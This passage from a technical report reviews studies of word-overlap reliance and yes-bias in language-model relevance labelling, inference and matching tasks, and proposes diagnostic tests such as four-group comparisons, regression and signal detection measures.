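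|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 70% | 58% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61% | 22% | 14% | 12% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57% | 19% | 13% | 10% |

Llama-3.1-8B had high recall and low precision. If there were equal numbers of relevant articles and top-ranked non-relevant ones, its precision would be about 0.56, barely better than guessing. The two OpenAI models were stricter and missed roughly four in ten relevant articles. Results for the 2010 collection were similar, although all three models accepted more of the relevant articles.

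Saha and colleagues tested whether shared words explained Llama's false positives. They scored the non-relevant articles ranked 1 to 100 with BM25, a keyword-matching method, and compared these scores with the probability that the model assigned to "relevant". The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.26 for one collection and 0.28 for the other. They concluded that false positives are not strongly associated with the presence of query words, contrary to Alaofi and colleagues.

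A weak correlation in this sample is poor evidence that shared words matter little. All the articles were near the top of a list merged from many search runs, so most of them probably match the query's words well. When a cause varies little within a sample, its correlation with the outcome is low even if its effect is large. Suppose every article in the sample contains at least three of the query's words, and a model accepts any article that does. Shared words would cause all the false positives, but the keyword score wouldn't help predict the model's answers.

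The BM25 score may also be too rough a measure for this purpose. Longer queries and queries with rarer words produce higher scores for every article. If each correlation pools articles from different queries, these differences between queries would partly hide any relationship within a single query. The score also left out the longest part of the description, which the model had read.

False positives became less common further down the ranking. This would happen if the model responded to shared words, but also if it responded to the topic and ignored the exact words, because lower-ranked articles are usually also further from the query's topic. Neither the correlation nor the decline can therefore show which of the two the model responded to.

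The two studies also address different questions. Alaofi and colleagues showed that adding query words to a passage can change its label. Saha and colleagues asked how well keyword matching predicts which articles a model will favour in an ordinary collection. Shared words could easily affect labels and still account for only a small part of the errors. Llama-3.1-8B accepted more than half of the non-relevant articles even at ranks 700 to 800, which suggests it also has a considerable bias towards answering yes. The correlation analysis covered only this model because the other two gave no probabilities.

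In a second task, Saha and colleagues put six worked examples in the prompt and asked the models to copy out the relevant parts of articles already known to be relevant. Recall here is the share of the human-highlighted text that the model copied, and precision is the share of the copied text that people had highlighted. With one set of examples, Llama-3.1-8B copied more than half of the article in 81% of cases from the 2009 collection, with a recall of 0.71 and a precision of 0.52. GPT-4.1-mini, which had been strict when judging whole articles, now tended to copy too much, with a recall of 0.81 and a precision of 0.58. With a different set of six examples, its recall fell to 0.72 and its precision rose to 0.62. A model's balance between missing relevant material and including irrelevant material therefore depends on what it is asked to do and which examples it is given. The task didn't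 measure the effect of shared words.

### Related words instead of shared ones

In relevance labelling, the effect of a repeated word is hard to separate from that of a related topic. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (Sakib, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that related words can cause false positives even when the task doesn't involve matching two texts. In the study, models read the social history section of a patient's medical notes and decided whether the patient currently used drugs, had used them in the past, or neither. An answer counted as a false positive if the model reported drug use when the notes recorded none or left it unknown.

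The table gives the false-positive rates for Llama-3.1-70B, with no examples in the prompt and with three.

| Patient's notes | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Record alcohol use | 66% | 48% |
| Record no alcohol use, or leave it unknown | 29% | 12% |
| Record smoking | 61% | 36% |
| Record no smoking, or leave it unknown | 30% | 18% |

The model was much more likely to report drug use for people who drank or smoked. Sakib and colleagues reduced false positives with examples chosen to include different combinations of substance use and both positive and negative answers about drugs. These may have made it clearer that drinking doesn't imply drug use. In contrast, the three random examples given to GPT-3.5-Turbo made it accept more false HANS pairs.

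Sakib and colleagues also deleted the mentions of alcohol from the notes to test whether they caused the errors. With no examples in the prompt, the false-positive rate fell from 66% to 55% for patients who drank and from 29% to 25% for the others, so the gap narrowed only from 37 points to 30. The researchers conclude that the mentions of alcohol caused some of the errors, but something else must explain most of the gap. The notes of people who drink may differ in other ways that the model associates with drugs. Gender was apparently one of these, because among patients who drank, the rate was 71% for men and 54% for women.

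Results varied among other models. With three examples, Qwen-72B wrongly reported drug use for 53% of both the smokers and the others, so smoking did not affect its error rate. The study does not report precision or recall. It tested trigger words, which are more like the actors' names planted in film reviews than like word overlap, because the cue is in a single text and "alcohol" does not repeat any word in a question about drugs.

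### Finding the pairs as well as judging them

Most of the tasks so far give the model the texts to compare, but in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (Hossain and Karmaker, 2026), models had to find the pairs of clauses themselves. They read two accounts of the same subject, such as two news reports or two reviews of a scientific paper, and listed the clauses that agree, the clauses that conflict and the clauses with no counterpart in the other account.

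Hossain and Karmaker tested 14 open models of up to 35 billion parameters, with and without examples, and with chain-of-thought prompting. They used other language models to create most of the reference answers, but a person also extracted the clauses by hand for 100 pairs of accounts. The next table compares two models' answers, given without examples in the prompt, with the human answers.

| Model | Clauses to find | Precision | Recall |
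|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Agreeing pairs | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | Conflicting pairs | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Agreeing pairs | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Conflicting pairs | 0.61 | 0.66 |

More than four-fifths of the conflicts that Qwen3-8B listed were wrong, and it missed more than half of the real ones, so its low precision did not come with high recall. Precision and recall were much closer together for the larger Gemma model, released in 2026.

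The smaller model was much better at judging whether two given clauses conflict than at finding conflicts itself. On the full test set, its F1 for conflicts was 0.19 when it had to find them in the two accounts. When Hossain and Karmaker gave it a pair of clauses and asked whether they conflict, its F1 was 0.75. For agreement, the corresponding scores were 0.41 and 0.87.

Finding pairs is so much harder partly because the base rate of conflicts is low. The accounts average about 33 sentences each, so two accounts have roughly 1,070 possible sentence pairs, of which about two conflict. A model that checked every pair, found both real conflicts and wrongly accepted only 1% of the others would list about 11 false conflicts, and its precision would be around 0.16. The models read the accounts as a whole and don't check every pair, but the number of possible false matches is just as large.

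Hossain and Karmaker sorted 300 of Gemma-4-31B's errors by type, taking 75 from each of four tasks (they counted the unmatched clauses of each account separately). In 21.7% of these errors, the model chose clauses with related content that didn't have the required relation. In another 13.3%, both accounts contained the relevant information but the model linked the wrong clauses. Either reliance on word overlap or a poor grasp of the subject could produce both types of error.

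The model also often missed the connection when the accounts expressed corresponding information in very different words. Such wording appeared in 23.3% of the errors, a category that overlaps with the other error types. This resembles the reverse bias in BERT, which tended to reject entailed pairs with low overlap. But Hossain and Karmaker did not vary the number of shared words or compare word overlap between the cases the model got right and those it got wrong.

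### When the false pairs are random

One result in Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga's claim-matching test looks like reliance on word overlap. With ten examples in the prompt and the question "Can we infer that B?", Llama-3-8B had an accuracy of 59.7% but correctly rejected only 21.0% of the false pairs. The test has 500 true pairs and 500 false pairs, so the model got 597 pairs right by rejecting 105 false pairs and accepting 492 true ones. Its recall was therefore 492/500, or 0.98. It also accepted 395 false pairs, so its precision was 492/887, or 0.55.

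Shared words are an unlikely cause, however, because the false pairs combine unrelated claims. One pairs a post about the company Yeti cutting ties with the NRA Foundation with a claim about Donald Trump's old tweets on air strikes in Syria. Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga attribute many of Llama's errors to confusion about the prompt. The model sometimes compared the new claims with those in the examples instead of with each other. Its accuracy was 91.8% with the same examples but the question "Is it guaranteed true that B?", and 75.7% with the original question and no examples.

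A simple comparison method in the same study confirms that the false pairs were easy to reject. It accepted a pair of claims if the similarity of their vectors reached the median for true pairs in a separate sample. This threshold rejects about half of the true pairs by design, yet the method classified about 78% of the test pairs correctly, so it must have rejected almost all of the false ones. A lower threshold would probably have been much more accurate.

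*Agent-based Automated Claim Matching with Instruction-following LLMs* (Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga, 2025) used the same test pairs to study how to choose the ten examples. One method chose the most similar true pairs and the least similar false pairs. These examples fit a word-overlap rule about as well as the intended rule. With them, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the question about inference rose from 59% to 86%, while Mistral-7B's fell from 88% to 86%. Llama may have understood the task better, or it may have learned to rely on similarity. Either would improve its accuracy on this test, because the false pairs seldom share many words.

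The follow-up also found the opposite error, in which models reject true matches. When Mistral-7B used instructions that Llama had written, it rejected false pairs reliably but missed more of the true ones. These instructions asked, in various wordings, whether two statements describe the same event, topic or idea, and the model often answered no because a detail differed. With some other instructions, both models rejected a pair of claims about whether the series "Friends" would leave Netflix. They did so because the claims contradict each other, although one fact-check would settle both. Both claim-matching studies observed errors without testing the effect of word overlap.

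Product matching gave the clearest case of high precision with lower recall. In *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?*, Shrestha (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 2,194 pairs of products from two shops. Half the pairs were true matches and half were random combinations. For comparison, a simple overlap rule accepted a pair if at least a fifth of the distinct words in the two product names appeared in both.

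| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap rule | 0.994 | 0.910 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 0.999 | 0.902 |
| GPT-4o-mini, two examples and advice about model codes | 0.994 | 0.846 |

Without examples, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted only about one of the 1,097 false pairs and missed about a tenth of the true ones. The overlap rule did just as well, even though its threshold was low, but the two methods made different mistakes. The rule was right and GPT-4o-mini wrong on 67 pairs, mostly ones where the names had the same model code but different descriptions. On these pairs, GPT-4o-mini gave too little weight to a shared word that should have decided the answer. Another 64 pairs, mainly ones with few words in common, were ones that GPT-4o-mini got right and the rule got wrong.

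Shrestha tried to correct this by instructing the model to treat matching codes as strong evidence and adding two worked examples to the prompt. In a trial on the 67 errors and 50 other pairs, the new prompt corrected 28 errors and introduced only one. But on the full test, it lowered recall from 0.902 to 0.846, apparently because the model now relied too much on codes. The prompt combined the instruction with examples, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the examples.

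A second task in the same study is also evidence that GPT-4o-mini does not rely on word overlap alone. Given a product title and a manufacturer, the model had to decide whether the manufacturer was right. Of 500 listings, 256 had the right manufacturer, but only 67 of those titles contained its name. A rule requiring the name to appear would accept only those 67 (26%), whereas GPT-4o-mini accepted 213 (83%) without examples in the prompt. For instance, it matched "SYMC" in a title to Symantec. It also accepted 39 of the 244 wrong manufacturers, often because it judged an unfamiliar name plausible. Shrestha created the wrong pairings by swapping manufacturers at random, so they may be easier to detect than real labelling errors.

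The product-matching scores are probably too favourable for real catalogues. Shrestha cites other researchers who tested zero-shot prompting on products from the same two shops and got an F1 of 0.849, compared with 0.948 here. Their test had 1,028 true pairs and 8,547 false ones, and Shrestha suggests that this imbalance explains the difference. But at that base rate, using the precision formula from earlier in the report, GPT-4o-mini's recall of 0.902 and a false-positive rate of about 0.001 would give a precision of about 0.99 and an F1 of about 0.94. Even a false-positive rate of 0.005 would give an F1 of about 0.93, so most of the difference must come from something else, such as harder false pairs, another model or another prompt.

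GPT-4o-mini's false-positive rate was far higher in Saha and colleagues' test, where it accepted 19% of the non-relevant articles from the top of the ranking. Judging an article is a different task from matching two products, so the choice of false pairs may not explain the whole difference.

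## Telling overlap reliance from other causes of too many yes answers

High recall with low precision shows that a model answers yes too often, but not why. In the claim-matching test, Llama-3-8B had a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.55, even though the false pairs shared few words. To find the cause, a tester has to check which false pairs the model accepts.

### Four groups of pairs

A tester can split the test pairs by whether the relation holds and whether word overlap is high or low, then measure the yes-rate, the share of yes answers, in each of the four groups. The most useful comparison is between the two groups of false pairs, where the relation does not hold. If a model relies on overlap, its yes-rate on false pairs will be much higher when overlap is high than when it is low. If it has a yes-bias, its yes-rate on false pairs will be high even when overlap is low.

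The table shows two invented models judging the same 500 pairs.

| Group | Pairs | Yes-rate, model X | Yes-rate, model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, high overlap | 90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| True, low overlap | 10 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| False, high overlap | 300 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| False, low overlap | 100 | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| **Recall** | | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| **Precision** | | 0.25 | 0.22 |

On average, model X accepts 88.5 of the 100 true pairs and 260 of the 400 false ones, so its precision is 88.5/348.5, or about 0.25. Model Y accepts 96.6 and 348, for a precision of about 0.22. Both models have high recall and low precision, so telling them apart requires comparing their yes-rates on the two groups of false pairs. These rates differ by 0.80 for model X and only 0.04 for model Y. If all 400 false pairs had low overlap, model X's precision would rise to 0.82, while model Y's would stay at 0.22.

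A model can also have both faults. If it answered yes to 95% of the false pairs with high word overlap and 50% of those with low overlap, that would suggest a considerable yes-bias as well as reliance on overlap.

In the smallest group, three yes answers out of ten are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 0.11 to 0.60. This uncertainty matters little here because the diagnosis depends mainly on the 400 false pairs.

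Rajaee and colleagues measured accuracy by overlap and label for two models fine-tuned on MNLI and tested on SNLI. Converted to yes-rates, some of their results are:

| Overlap | BERT, true pairs | BERT, false pairs | RoBERTa, true pairs | RoBERTa, false pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 86.7% | 99.7% | 82.4% |
| 0.8 to just under 1 | 92.9% | 17.0% | 95.9% | 7.3% |
| Above 0 but under 0.2 | 55.5% | 3.3% | 68.6% | 4.0% |
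| 0 | 61.6% | 4.8% | 77.2% | 6.4% |

Both models resemble model X. Most of the rise in their yes-rate on false pairs comes at full overlap, so the cut-off between high and low overlap matters. If a tester counted overlap of 0.8 or more as high, and nine in ten false pairs in that group had less than full overlap, BERT's yes-rate across all the group's false pairs would be only about 24%, and its reliance on overlap would look mild.

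### The same comparison as a regression

A logistic regression can express the four yes-rates in one equation:

logit P(yes) = b0 + b1·truth + b2·overlap + b3·truth·overlap

The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Here truth is 1 for a true pair and 0 for a false one, and overlap is 1 if high and 0 if low. The coefficients for the two invented models are:

| Coefficient | Meaning | Model X | Model Y |
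|---|---|---|---|
| b0 | Log-odds of yes for a false pair with low overlap | −2.94 | 1.66 |
| b1 | Effect of truth when overlap is low | 2.10 | 0.93 |
| b2 | Effect of high overlap on a false pair | 4.68 | 0.33 |
| b3 | Change in the effect of truth when overlap is high | −0.89 | 0.56 |

A high b0 indicates yes-bias, and a high b2 indicates overlap reliance. High overlap multiplies model X's odds of wrongly answering yes by about 108 and model Y's by 1.4. Model X's negative b3 means truth affects its answers less when overlap is high.

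With only four groups, the regression adds no information beyond the yes-rates. It becomes more useful when the tester enters overlap as a number from 0 to 1 or adds other variables, such as text length. When overlap is entered as a number, b0 describes a false pair with no overlap, which is an extrapolation if the test has no such pairs. A single straight-line term for overlap would also fit BERT badly, because its yes-rate jumps at full overlap. A separate variable for full overlap would capture the jump.

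### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of human perception, describes an observer who answers yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies it to language models. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence for true and false cases, in units of its spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. With R for recall and F for the false-positive rate:

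d′ = z(R) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(R) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is about 1.64. A negative c means the model is biased towards answering yes.

| Pairs | Model X, d′ | Model X, c | Model Y, d′ | Model Y, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.82 | −0.79 | 0.70 | −1.48 |
| High overlap | 0.61 | −1.34 | 0.71 | −1.53 |
| Low overlap | 1.12 | 1.08 | 0.48 | −1.24 |

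Over all pairs, both models have a negative criterion and seem to have a yes-bias. But model X leans towards no on low-overlap pairs and towards yes on high-overlap pairs, while model Y leans towards yes on both.

The regression gives the same quantities if z replaces the logit and truth is coded as −½ for false pairs and ½ for true ones. The coefficient for overlap is then the drop in c from low to high overlap, and the interaction is the change in d′. Neither calculation shows whether shared words lower the model's threshold or count as evidence, because adding a fixed amount of evidence to every high-overlap pair has the same effect on the yes-rates as lowering the threshold by that amount.

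The theory assumes that a change in response bias shifts the criterion without changing sensitivity. *Represented but misread* (2026) found this approximately true of language models. In 14 comparisons, no condition was saturated, so the criterion had room to move. The criterion shifted reliably in all of them, and sensitivity in only three. The paper concludes that the criterion is a property of the model and the prompt together. A tester should therefore use the same prompt for all four groups and not treat the result as a fixed property of the model.

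These numbers can be distorted when a model makes no false positives, as GPT-4 did on one group of HANS pairs, because z(F) is then infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which studies when models refuse requests, uses a standard correction that adds 0.5 to each count of yes answers and 1 to each total.

The formulas also assume that the evidence has the same spread for both kinds of case. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found unequal spreads in every model it tested, especially the instruction-tuned ones. When the spreads are unequal, moving the threshold can change the calculated d′ even if the model distinguishes the cases just as well. A small difference in d′ between high-overlap and low-overlap pairs is therefore weak evidence of a real difference in sensitivity.

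### Why HANS cannot separate the two causes

Overlap is 1 for every pair in HANS, so the regression reduces to:

logit P(yes) = (b0 + b2) + (b1 + b3)·truth

HANS can measure the two sums but not the individual coefficients. The sum b0 + b2 is 1.73 for model X and 1.99 for model Y, although one relies on overlap and the other has a yes-bias. More pairs of the same kind would make the estimates of the sums more precise but would not separate the coefficients.

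The BERT model that McCoy and colleagues tested had a recall of 0.97 and a false-positive rate of 0.88 on HANS, the same rates as model Y on high-overlap pairs. But the BERT model that Rajaee and colleagues fine-tuned on the same data rejected over 95% of the false pairs with no overlap. BERT therefore no longer resembles a yes-biased model once the test includes such pairs.

Results on ordinary sentence pairs can help interpret results on HANS. Yuan and colleagues counted how often each model predicted each label on their balanced sample of MNLI pairs. With no examples in the prompt, LLaMA2-Chat-13B and ChatGLM3-6B predicted entailment too often, while GPT-3.5-Turbo, LLaMA2-Chat-7B and Mistral-7B tended to predict neutral.

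LLaMA2-Chat-7B and LLaMA2-Chat-13B both accepted about 60% of the false HANS pairs that only shared words, but these leanings suggest different explanations. The 7B model was reluctant to predict entailment on ordinary pairs, so overlap is a likely cause of its errors on HANS. A yes-bias may explain some of the 13B model's errors but not all, because its accuracy on the ordinary pairs was 54.3%, well above the score for always predicting entailment. This comparison is only rough because HANS sentences also differ from MNLI sentences in length, vocabulary and grammar.

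### Changing the wording and keeping the answer

A tester can avoid many of these differences by writing the pairs for all four groups from one premise, such as "The doctor phoned the lawyer after lunch."

| Hypothesis | Overlap | Follows? | Overlap reliance | Yes-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor phoned the lawyer. | 5/5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The physician called the attorney. | 2/5 | Yes | No | Yes |
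| The lawyer phoned the doctor. | 5/5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| The attorney called the physician. | 2/5 | No | No | Yes |

The last two columns show how a model would answer if it had only that fault, in its extreme form. All four hypotheses have five words and describe a call between the same two people. To reject either false hypothesis, the model must identify who made the call, so inference errors alone are unlikely to explain a higher yes-rate for the third than for the fourth.

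This set still needs a false hypothesis on another subject, such as "The bakery sells fresh bread." A model that treats "attorney" as a match for "lawyer" might accept all four hypotheses in the table, just as a yes-biased model would. Only the yes-biased model should also accept the bakery hypothesis.

Testers can also add the same words to both sentences. Yuan and colleagues point out that joining a statement that is always true to a sentence leaves its logical relations unchanged, so adding one of their phrases, such as "and red is red", to both premise and hypothesis would raise overlap without changing the right answer. For example, the premise "A woman is reading on a train" and the hypothesis "My brother sold his car" have an overlap of 0/5, which rises to 4/9 when "and red is red" is added to the end of both.

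The odd phrase may affect the model's answers even apart from the overlap it adds. GPT-4's accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 85.6% to 67.4% when Yuan and colleagues inserted such phrases repeatedly. A control could insert a different phrase into each text, which adds the same number of words but fewer shared ones. The experiment that inserted query words into search results also changed the wording, and would have benefited from a similar control.

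Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026, *Compared to What?*) show why such controls matter. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases, compared with 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. The first result alone would have looked like sensitivity to gender. They recommend comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes the same share of tokens, because heavier paraphrasing changes more answers.

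The direction in which the model's answers change is also informative. In this invented example, a tester edits 200 false pairs in two ways and compares the model's answer to each edited pair with its answer to the original.

| Edit | No became yes | Yes became no | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add shared words | 30 | 6 | 18% |
| Paraphrase, same overlap | 15 | 14 | 14.5% |

Adding shared words and paraphrasing change similar shares of answers, but the added words mostly change them to yes. McNemar's test checks whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain. Its statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum, which is 24²/36 = 16 for the added words and 1²/29 = 0.03 for the paraphrases. Only the first is above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level.

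A model's probabilities can reveal effects too small to change many answers. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, but it changed the chosen answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. The same method would work for overlap, with edits coded +1 if they add shared words and −1 if they remove them. Some commercial models don't provide these probabilities. A paraphrase can also accidentally alter the meaning, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

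### Other differences between the groups

Testers who use existing pairs without editing them have to check whether the four groups differ in other ways, such as length. A two-word hypothesis reaches full overlap more easily than a twenty-word one, and a long passage will contain more of a query's words by chance. If a model also answers yes more often for short hypotheses or long passages regardless of overlap, length could produce a gap that looks like overlap reliance.

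The effect of topic is harder to separate from that of overlap. Randomly combined texts make false pairs with low overlap, but they are usually about different subjects, while the texts in high-overlap false pairs are usually about the same one. A model that accepts any pair on the same topic would wrongly accept many more of the high-overlap pairs, even if it ignored shared words. Ruling out this explanation requires low-overlap false pairs on the same topic, like the one about the attorney and the physician.

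When examples vary little in word overlap, a test can miss a model's reliance on it. This may be why keyword scores correlated only weakly with Llama's false positives. In the regression, the narrow range makes the estimate of b2 very uncertain.

Wrong labels alone can create a gap in yes-rate between high-overlap and low-overlap false pairs. Suppose a model accepts 95% of true pairs and 5% of false ones at any overlap, but a fifth of the high-overlap pairs labelled false are really true. Its measured yes-rate for that group will be 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.23, compared with 0.05 for correctly labelled low-overlap false pairs. Rajaee and colleagues warn that SNLI has some noisy examples, especially in its rarer groups, which include false pairs with full overlap. Rereading a sample of the supposed false positives would show how serious the problem is.

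### A preference for certain answer words

A model may be biased towards the word "yes" itself, whatever the question. The four-group design would not distinguish this from any other yes-bias, but negating the question can. A model that classifies too many pairs as matches should answer yes to "Does B follow from A?" and no to "Does B fail to follow from A?", whereas a model biased towards the word would tend to answer yes to both.

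Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models differently worded binary questions about legal texts, including some NLI questions. A neutral prompt asked whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void", while others asked "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Braun concluded that in English the models favour "no", whether that answer expresses agreement or disagreement.

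The study's counts don't support that conclusion well. Braun compared the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model chose the second option, such as "void", in the neutral prompt. But "no, I don't disagree" corresponds to the first option. A consistent model should say yes to exactly one of the two opposite questions about each text, so half of its answers should be yes. The table shows the counts for the 3,394 English texts.

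| Model | Yes to "agree" | Yes to "disagree" | Yes to either, share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | 63% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | 60% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | 49% |

By this measure, four of the models favour "yes" and GPT-4o has almost no preference. Some of the excess may come from misreading "disagree" as "agree", since a model that did so would often answer yes to both questions. The order of the options in the neutral prompt may also have influenced the answers. Braun still showed that the wording of a question affects the answers, so a tester should try more than one pair of answer words before concluding that overlap is the cause.

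### Hypotheses the model already believes

A model may also answer yes because it has learned from other text that the hypothesis is true, even if the premise doesn't support it. McKenna, Li and colleagues call this attestation bias in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023). For instance, "George Bush resided in Texas" doesn't imply that "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but a model may answer yes because it remembers the second statement.

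"Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks" reports tests of LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B on pairs in which both sentences contain the same two names or noun phrases. Each model first judged whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown without seeing the premise. The premise's verb phrase was then replaced with a random one from the same dataset, so that the hypothesis almost never followed. The models were 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" when they had judged the hypothesis true. A manual check found that 9.6% of the new pairs were in fact entailments, so a few of these apparent errors were correct answers.

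A second experiment separates this bias from overlap more clearly. McKenna and colleagues took true and false pairs and replaced the names with others of the same type, making the same change in both sentences. The right answer stayed the same, and the overlap was essentially unchanged. The table gives GPT-3.5's results.

| Names in both sentences | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.4% | 92.3% |
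| Placeholders such as "location X" | 65.1% | 75.7% |
| Random uncommon names | 65.5% | 66.5% |
| Random common names | 68.8% | 55.3% |

With the original names, GPT-3.5 had high recall and fairly low precision, the pattern that overlap reliance often produces. But recall fell by up to 37 points when only the names changed, which overlap reliance can't explain. The model was apparently using the names to recall facts. LLaMA and PaLM, which had only been pretrained, showed the same kind of effect, so instruction tuning isn't necessary for it.

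These models are old, but later work still finds the problem. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the truth of the hypothesis on its own as a "fragile proxy" for entailment in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*. In *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the bias with test sets whose answers conflict with it. In the four-group design, a tester can ask the model about each hypothesis without its premise and add the answer to the regression. HANS largely avoids the problem because a model can't have memorized whether an unnamed doctor visited an unnamed lawyer.

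Word frequency is another possible cause. A specific verb often implies a more general one, as "whisper" implies "talk", and general verbs tend to be more common, so a model may say yes because the hypothesis has the more common verb. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, divided an NLI test set by whether this pattern pointed to the right answer. LLaMA-3-70B scored 84.3 when it did and 70.6 when it didn't, on a measure of how well the model separates true from false pairs. Replacing words with synonyms can therefore change the answers through frequency as well as overlap. A tester could balance this out by replacing "phoned" with "called" in half of the premises and "called" with "phoned" in the other half.

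### Comparing the strength of cues

A method from 2026 compares how strongly different features of a text influence what a classifier learns. Suppose one class of training texts is all Spanish code and the other is all English prose. The classifier could learn to separate them by language or by whether they are code. Its answers for Spanish prose and English code, which were not in the training data, show which feature it learned.

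The researchers averaged the log-odds of one feature over the other across these two new groups. They then gave each feature a strength s, so that the average for features i and j is roughly s(i) − s(j), much as the difference between two chess ratings predicts the result of a game. They tested 37 features, mostly on a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B. For fine-tuned classifiers, strengths calculated from the other pairs predicted the winner of a new pair 92.4% of the time. Language was among the strongest features, and whether a text contained a false claim was among the weakest.

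Word overlap was not one of the 37 features, since the classifiers judged single passages. But the design carries over to pairs of texts. A tester could train a classifier on true pairs with high overlap and false pairs with low overlap, then test it on the other two groups. Si and colleagues' ambiguous prompts followed the same plan with examples instead of training. In terms of the regression, the advantage of overlap over truth is:

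½ [logit P(yes | false, high overlap) − logit P(yes | true, low overlap)] = ½ (b2 − b1)

The term b0 cancels, so a general yes-bias doesn't affect the result. The formula gives 1.29 for the yes-rates of invented model X, where overlap outweighs truth, and −0.30 for those of invented model Y, where truth slightly outweighs overlap. The method is intended, however, to measure which cue a model learns from ambiguous training data, not how often it makes mistakes in ordinary use.

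## Telling overlap reliance from reasoning errors

A reasoning error is one in which the model uses the relevant information and draws the wrong conclusion. It can produce the same wrong answer as overlap reliance. Yuan and colleagues give this pair, which Gemini-Pro labelled as entailment:

> The manager near the professor recommended the bankers.
>
> The professor recommended the bankers.

The grammar shows that the manager did the recommending. A model that relies on overlap says yes without using the grammar, because the words match. A model that uses the grammar can still go wrong in two ways. It may take the nearest noun, "professor", as the subject of "recommended". Or it may read the sentence correctly but infer too much, for example that anyone near the manager also did the recommending.

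High-overlap negatives also make reasoning errors likely. Two texts that share nearly all their words can differ only in small ways, such as role (who mentioned whom), scope (whether a clause comes under "if" or "unless") or number (15 kettles or 50). A model can reject most random pairs just because the topics differ. High-overlap negatives are therefore harder, and even a model that doesn't rely on word overlap could do worse on them. Comparing false pairs with high and low overlap, as in the four-group design, separates overlap reliance from reasoning errors only if the two groups are about equally hard.

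### A sequence of checks

A tester can vary the example and see which answers change. In the table, the premise is "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" except in the last row. Each of the four columns on the right shows how a model would answer if it had only that column's fault, in its extreme form.

| Hypothesis | Right answer | Matches words | Matches an unbroken run | Misreads who acted | Infers too much |
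|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The professor recommended the bankers. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The academic endorsed the financiers. | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The executive endorsed the financiers. | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| The bankers recommended the professor. | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| The professor recommended the bankers. (New premise: "The professor near the manager recommended the bankers.") | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

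All four faults give the same answer to the original pair, but each gives a different pattern over the five rows.

The tester can also show the model only the premise and ask who recommended the bankers. If the model answers "the manager" but still accepts the original hypothesis, it can find the right information but either didn't use it or inferred too much from it. If it answers "the professor", it has misread the sentence, though the run of words "the professor recommended the bankers" may have caused the error.

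A right answer doesn't prove that the model works out roles reliably. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* that simple heuristics or memorised patterns can also produce one. A model that always names the first noun would get this question right but would fail on "The bankers were recommended by the manager near the professor".

Their experiments also suggest how a model could answer the direct question correctly and still misjudge the pair. They compared sentence vectors in four pretrained models of up to 8 billion parameters. In all four, "The lawyer saved the author" tended to be closer to "The author saved the lawyer" than to either of two paraphrases, "The author was saved by the lawyer" and "The attorney rescued the writer". About 120 people who rated such sentences tended to judge the paraphrases more similar. Yet some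 of BERT's attention heads captured who acted on whom, so a model can evidently hold this information without it having much influence on the sentence vector.

The second and third rows of the table restate the pair with the same logic but without most of the shared words. If the model now rejects the false hypothesis and accepts the true one, shared words probably caused the original error. If it rejects both, it may not treat "academic" and "professor", or "executive" and "manager", as equivalent. If it accepts the false one, exact word matching can't fully explain the error, but the model may be matching related words. Testing "The financiers endorsed the academic" would help show whether the model is doing this or misread the premise, since only a model that matches related words should accept it.

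Rewording can also reveal correct answers that depend on word overlap. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) defines shortcut reasoning as reasoning whose answer passes when a hint is present and fails when the hint is removed. A model meets this definition if it accepts "The manager recommended the bankers" but rejects the version about the executive, provided it knows the synonyms.

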